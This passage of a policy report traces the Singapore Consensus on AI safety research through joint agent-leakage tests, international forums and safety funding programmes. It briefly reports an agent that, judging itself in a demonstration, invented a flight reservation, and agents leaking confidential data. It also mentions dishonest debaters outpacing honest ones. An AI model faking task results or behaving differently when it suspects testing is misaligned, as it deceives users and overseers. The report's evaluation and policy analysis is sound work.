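Later tests moved from models' answers to agents' actions. In the Network's third joint exercise, in mid-2025, Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led work on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as a participant. Two members of South Korea's institute, Kihyuk Nam and Taewhi Lee, contributed to both this exercise and the 2025 Consensus, so they could have brought ideas from one to the other. But the exercise came so soon after the Consensus that its organisers had probably already chosen the topics, and companies' rapid adoption of agents was reason enough to test them.

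South Korea and Singapore then ran a more detailed test of their own. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) examines whether agents leak data during ordinary office work, when nobody is attacking them. Each institute designed six scenarios. In one, an agent must arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes mention that the agent's employer may sue the other company, and the agent must remind its colleagues of this without telling the other company.

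Both institutes ran all twelve scenarios ten times on each of three models, for a total of 720 runs. They built their test environments separately to see whether the results would agree. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs against yes-or-no questions written for each task, scoring correctness and safety separately. Without separate scores, an agent that leaked nothing only because it never sent an email would look safe.

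No model did well at both completing the task and following the safety rules. Agents completed between 15% and 58% of runs without either kind of error, depending on the model, the environment and the set of scenarios. In one scenario, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands to know the supplier and its prices. In Singapore's environment, two models did everything the task required in every run but also broke at least one safety rule each time.

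On Singapore's scenarios, the best model had 58% flawless runs in Singapore's environment but only 35% in South Korea's. The gap was almost entirely in correctness, since the model was fully safe in nearly every run in both environments. The other two models' results differed by only a few points between environments. Human reviewers agreed with the grading model's grades on more than 95% of the questions they checked, so grading errors probably do not explain the gap.

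Agreement was worse in an earlier round. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), published in January, describes that round, which covered 11 scenarios and a different set of models. The best model completed 39% of its runs flawlessly in Singapore and 8% in South Korea, and human reviewers disagreed with the grader on 18% of safety questions. The institutes later changed both the models and the method, so some of the improvement may be due to the change of models.

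This is useful work on making measurements of AI precise and repeatable, a problem that the Consensus lists under risk assessment. It also bears on test awareness. When a flight-booking site would not load, one agent decided that it was in a demonstration and made up a reservation. But Baek and colleagues trace the project to the Network's third exercise, where agents had mishandled sensitive data even though no one was attacking them, and they do not cite the Consensus. None of the eight authors contributed to either edition of the Consensus.

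The red-teaming challenge also changed focus. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested applications for data leaks, observed by members of the Network and of a working group of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. IMDA presents it as an updated version of the 2024 challenge. Singapore's joint tests have thus moved steadily from stereotypes to leaks and from models to working products, and its domestic testing schemes are moving in the same direction.

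### Ministers, the OECD, India and the UN

IMDA presented the Consensus at a ministerial roundtable during the agency's technology summit in late May 2025, within a month of the document's publication. The stated aim was "to bridge research and policies on AI safety" (IMDA, *Asia Tech x Singapore 2025 Recap*, 2025). IMDA does not name a decision that followed.

IMDA staff wrote *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's website with a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the OECD's. They say that the Consensus fits the OECD's AI Principles and that a new OECD project to compare AI with human abilities supports the Consensus's goals. Karine Perset, an OECD official, contributed to the 2025 edition of the Consensus. Her participation is better evidence of OECD interest than the article is, but it is not an OECD endorsement.

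Lee Tiedrich, who is a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report and not part of the Singapore government, moderated a panel at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. Tiedrich introduced a question to Teo by citing the Consensus and ASEAN's AI guide as signs of Singapore's leadership. The mention was a courtesy to a guest, and Tiedrich did not connect the Consensus with any decision. Teo replied mainly about aviation, regulation and testing, and later said that the second ISE would update the research priorities.

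On another panel that day, the moderator asked for priorities for the next twelve months, and Teo named an update of the Consensus and better testing tools. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the discussion. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, recommended the OECD's own principles, its reporting system for AI developers and its planned common format for incident reports. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, spoke about ASEAN's new AI safety network and warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. IMDA staff had hoped that ASEAN countries would use the Consensus, but in the summary only Teo mentions it, even though the audience was friendly to it. Stuart Russell, who spoke, served on both Consensus committees, and the organiser Nicolas Miailhe and the investor Jaan Tallinn later contributed to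 the 2026 edition.

The Singapore Consensus has weaker links with the UN. The General Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, for July 2026 in Geneva. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus came out that month, and Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme contributed to it. Neither fact shows that delegates used the text.

The International AI Safety Report would be a more natural place to cite the Consensus, but a citation there would be weak evidence of independent uptake. Bengio, who chairs the Report, sat on both Consensus committees, and Stephen Clare, who works on the Report, contributed to the 2026 edition of the Consensus.

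### The United States and China

The more ambitious claim that the Consensus bridged the divide between the United States and China has some truth among researchers and companies. The 2025 committee included Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang from China and Russell, Song and Tegmark from American universities. The other Chinese contributors included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Chaochao Lu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Contributors from American companies included Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI, Erik Jones of Anthropic and Dan Hendrycks of xAI.

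The Chinese role grew in 2026, with people from Chinese organisations helping to run the project. Tse, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory joined Xue and Zhang on the committee, which also had four members from American organisations. Concordia AI supplied one of the three lead writers and part of the secretariat. Contributors from large Chinese and American companies included Liu Dapeng of Alibaba, Xiao Yajun of Huawei, Katherine Lee of OpenAI and Summer Yue of Meta.

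It is much harder to draw conclusions about the Chinese and American governments, since contributors to the 2025 edition spoke only for themselves. The closest to official Chinese participation was in 2026, when Liu Bo and Hu Naying contributed from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The ministry presumably did not object to their taking part, but that is well short of adopting the priorities. No US federal official contributed, and employees of OpenAI or Meta do not represent the US government.

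The US government takes part in the Network. NIST announced the February statement on an official US site, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the July manual builds on NIST's work. China is not in the Network, but Chinese experts are part of the Consensus, which does not include the US government.

A real bridge would require the governments to work together, for example on a joint test. Tests for weapons-related abilities would run into the problem of state secrets that Bucknall and colleagues raised. A test like the one Singapore and South Korea ran would avoid most of that problem, since it only checks whether an AI office assistant keeps information confidential.

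## Research funding

The Singapore Consensus is partly a call for more research funding. In 2025 Song and colleagues called for "accelerated investment" so that safety research could keep up with commercial growth in AI capabilities. The 2026 edition calls for faster public and private investment, and gives this as the reason Singapore held the second ISE. Neither edition names a sum or creates a fund, so a government could claim to have met the request by adding a little to an existing grant programme.

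Bengio and colleagues judge that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. They report that revenue from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year, and that AI investment in 2026 is on track to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies. They give no matching figure for safety, so readers cannot tell from their text how wide the gap is or whether it is narrowing.

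Total funding for AI safety research is almost certainly smaller than the GDP of any of the world's 30 largest economies. Britain's Alignment Project, a safety research fund with 16 backers, is worth £27 million (about $36 million), while the 30th largest economy has a GDP of more than $400 billion. This comparison leaves out other grants and AI companies' internal safety spending, but those would have to be enormous to close the gap.

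### The offers Teo mentioned

In her speech at the second ISE on 18 May 2026, Teo welcomed offers to fund "global research projects prioritised through the Consensus". That sentence is the most direct official link between the Consensus and research funding.

Teo did not say who had made the offers, how much they were worth or which projects they were for. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of these details or of any money awarded. The 2026 edition, published two months after the speech, does not announce a fund. Nor does IMDA on its page about the meeting, though it too calls for more investment and says countries will need to cooperate to make the most of limited resources.

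It is unclear what the money would pay for. The Consensus lists research topics, not projects with teams, budgets or timetables. Either the organisers had a separate, unpublished list of projects, or Teo was using the word "projects" loosely. She also hoped that the projects would be "carried forward into action", which suggests that she had something fairly definite in mind.

Private donors are a plausible source of the offers. Jaan Tallinn, who contributed to the 2026 edition, has helped pay for safety research before, and a staff member of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences contributed in 2025. But there is no evidence that either made an offer. So far, the offers are promises from unnamed parties, reported by a host with an interest in showing progress. A grant announcement that named the Consensus as the basis for choosing its topics would be much better evidence.

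### Singapore's own research money

The Singaporean funding that most closely matches the Consensus is the *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) from AI Singapore, the national AI programme. It offers up to S$1.2 million per project over a maximum of three years. Its four themes are discrimination, copyright, social resilience and the control of AI agents. The last theme includes alignment, safety and evaluation, which are all central to the Consensus.

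AI Singapore announced the call on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the first ISE, and the call does not mention the Consensus. Applications opened on 22 May, two weeks after the Consensus came out, so applicants could have used it to write their proposals and reviewers could have considered it when choosing among proposals. But every proposal had to address one of the four themes that AI Singapore had already set.

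The call also differs from the Consensus, which leaves out governance research, because AI Singapore wanted technical and governance research in the same project. Each grant provides up to S$900,000 for technical researchers and up to S$300,000 for partners in the social sciences, humanities or arts. William Tjhi of AI Singapore contributed to the 2025 edition of the Consensus, but the programme had already been funding related work. AI Singapore's *AI Governance Research Grant Call* (2023) invited research on reducing AI's risks through fairness, transparency, safety and privacy.

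In January 2026, the government committed a much larger sum, more than S$1 billion, to public AI research through 2030. Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) lists responsible AI among the priorities, along with systems that use fewer resources. The money must also fund training from pre-university to faculty level and help industries that want to adopt AI. EDB's *Singapore to invest S$1 billion over five years* describes further spending on applied research and engineering skills. The total is therefore a poor guide to spending on safety. The inclusion of responsible AI isn't evidence of the Consensus's influence either, because the theme is too broad and has too long a history in Singapore.

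Other Singaporean programmes add little funding for AI safety research. The National Research Foundation's AI-for-Science scheme offers up to S$2 million per project in one of its calls, according to C2D3's *Restricted call*, but it funds the use of AI for scientific discovery, not work on making AI safer. Singapore's AI safety institute, the Digital Trust Centre, works in partnership with IMDA. It lists the Consensus among the resources on its website, but there seem to be no public figures for any grants it makes.

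The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), a separate organisation, ran a small fellowship from 21 September to 4 December 2026. According to SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, the programme offered S$5,000 a month, housing and travel, and up to US$30,000 of computing per project, with mentors from institutions such as Oxford, Tsinghua and Concordia AI. Like the Consensus, it brought together safety researchers from China and the West, and several of SASH's people contributed to the 2026 edition of the Consensus. It is the kind of modest project that a private donor might have offered to support in May, but it has no known link to the offers Teo mentioned.

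### Britain's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a fund run by UK AISI, is a useful comparison because it began less than three months after the Consensus came out and covers some of the same problems. The UK government announced it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, and by February 2026 new backers had raised the total to £27 million.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* confirms the widely reported figures of £27 million and 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 per project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* adds that the projects are in eight countries. In February, UK AISI described the £27 million as the amount available, but its project website, *The Alignment Project*, now reports that it has awarded more than that to over 60 projects.

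The money comes from a mixture of sources:

- **Public bodies:** UK AISI, the safety institutes of Canada and Australia, the research funder UKRI and the research agency ARIA
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services
- **Philanthropies, investors and others:** Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the Canadian research institute CIFAR and several more

The February announcements give a separate figure only for OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million.

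The fund received over 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Some of the rejected applications must have been weak, but these numbers support the Consensus's claim that safety research could use more money. The government had promised a second round for summer 2026. UK AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

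### How UK AISI chose its topics

The call for applications covers research on how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and on how to design systems that do not try. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute judged first-stage proposals on their relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on whether the team could deliver. Each backer could also score full applications by its own criteria, so the final selection reflects more than the institute's priorities.

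Neither this guidance nor the institute's overview of its research areas mentions the Consensus. In the overview, UK AISI says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". That is nearly the opposite of following a consensus, since a topic that more than 100 experts have just agreed on is less likely to be underrated. The institute also points applicants who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the research group Redwood, but not to the Consensus, even though three of its staff had contributed to it a few months earlier.

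The institute's own earlier work is a clearer source for the topics. techUK (2025) dates the institute's general research agenda to 6 May 2025, two days before the Consensus came out. On 7 May, the UK AISI alignment team published a more detailed plan. The team would turn each proposal for aligning AI into a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Gaps in the sketches would show what research was missing. The team expected many gaps to be well-defined problems in established fields, and it planned to pay specialists in those fields who were not yet working on alignment.

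Its main example was debate, a training method in which AI systems argue over a question under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. One known weakness is that a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument too tangled for an honest opponent to refute in a feasible amount of time. A specialist in the theory of computation could work on this problem without knowing much about chatbots.

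The July call followed this plan closely. UK AISI organised the research questions by academic discipline, and acknowledged that many concern debate and similar methods because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. The grants fit the plan too. One went to a team including the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI. Another supports work at Stanford on a training method whose results are easier to predict.

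### A grant call as a source for the Consensus

UK AISI opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025, before the first ISE. UK AISI's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 each, and Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the programme's total as £5 million. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists its four priorities: safeguards against misuse, methods of controlling AI systems, alignment, and more resilient infrastructure.

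Song and colleagues name UK AISI among the sources for the 2025 Consensus, citing the Challenge Fund's list of priority research areas. In this case, the documented influence is that of a funder on the Consensus.

Even the largest change in the 2026 edition, the new part on societal resilience, has a precedent in British funding. UK AISI's first grant scheme, which supported 20 projects, aimed to make society more resilient to AI-related risks. Its *Our Research Agenda* also listed societal resilience as one of six risk areas, a year before the Consensus added a part on it. The 2026 contributors made the change mainly because of the year's incidents, but a British funder would not have needed the Consensus to learn of the subject.

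### An industry fund

The AI Safety Fund, worth over $10 million, allows a similar check outside government. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as backers, along with Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The independent Meridian Institute runs the grants. In April 2024 the fund said its future open calls would support research on identifying serious risks from frontier models, evaluating ways to address them, and putting protections in place.

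These aims resemble the Consensus's division into risk assessment, development and control, but the fund published them a year earlier. Granted AI dates the second group of grants to December 2025, after the Consensus, but also lists a November 2024 notice of an upcoming funding opportunity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes grants for tests of whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks and for a University of Toronto study of how sanctions might regulate groups of interacting agents. Seven months after the Toronto grant, Bengio and colleagues recommended research on institutions that penalise unacceptable behaviour by agents.

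### Did funders follow the Consensus?

| Programme | Amount | Topics public by | Link to the Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | April 2024 | Topics came first |
| UK AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | March 2025 | Source for the 2025 edition |
| AI Singapore joint call | Up to S$1.2 million per project | April 2025 | None stated |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | July 2025 | None stated |

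The funders' priorities most likely resemble those of the Consensus because both drew on the same researchers and agendas. Only the Alignment Project published its call after the Consensus, and its topics came largely from work that UK AISI had already published. A White House call for similar funding may also explain the timing. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that it came a week before the launch.

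Bengio, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood all contributed to the 2025 Consensus and also sit on the Alignment Project's advisory board. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, received one of the grants, for an AI system designed to have as little agency as possible. The 2026 edition of the Consensus recommends using non-agentic AI systems as safer guardrails for agents. A funder who supports this idea could have got it from the Consensus or just as easily from Bengio.

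The Consensus could have helped to raise money even if it did not change what the money was for. Staff of Schmidt Sciences and ARIA contributed to it in Singapore in April 2025, and both organisations were backing the Alignment Project by July. They might have been more willing to join after meeting UK AISI's staff there and seeing how many experts thought the field needed more investment. However, none of the backers has said so, and Schmidt Sciences was already funding AI safety research through the AI Safety Fund.
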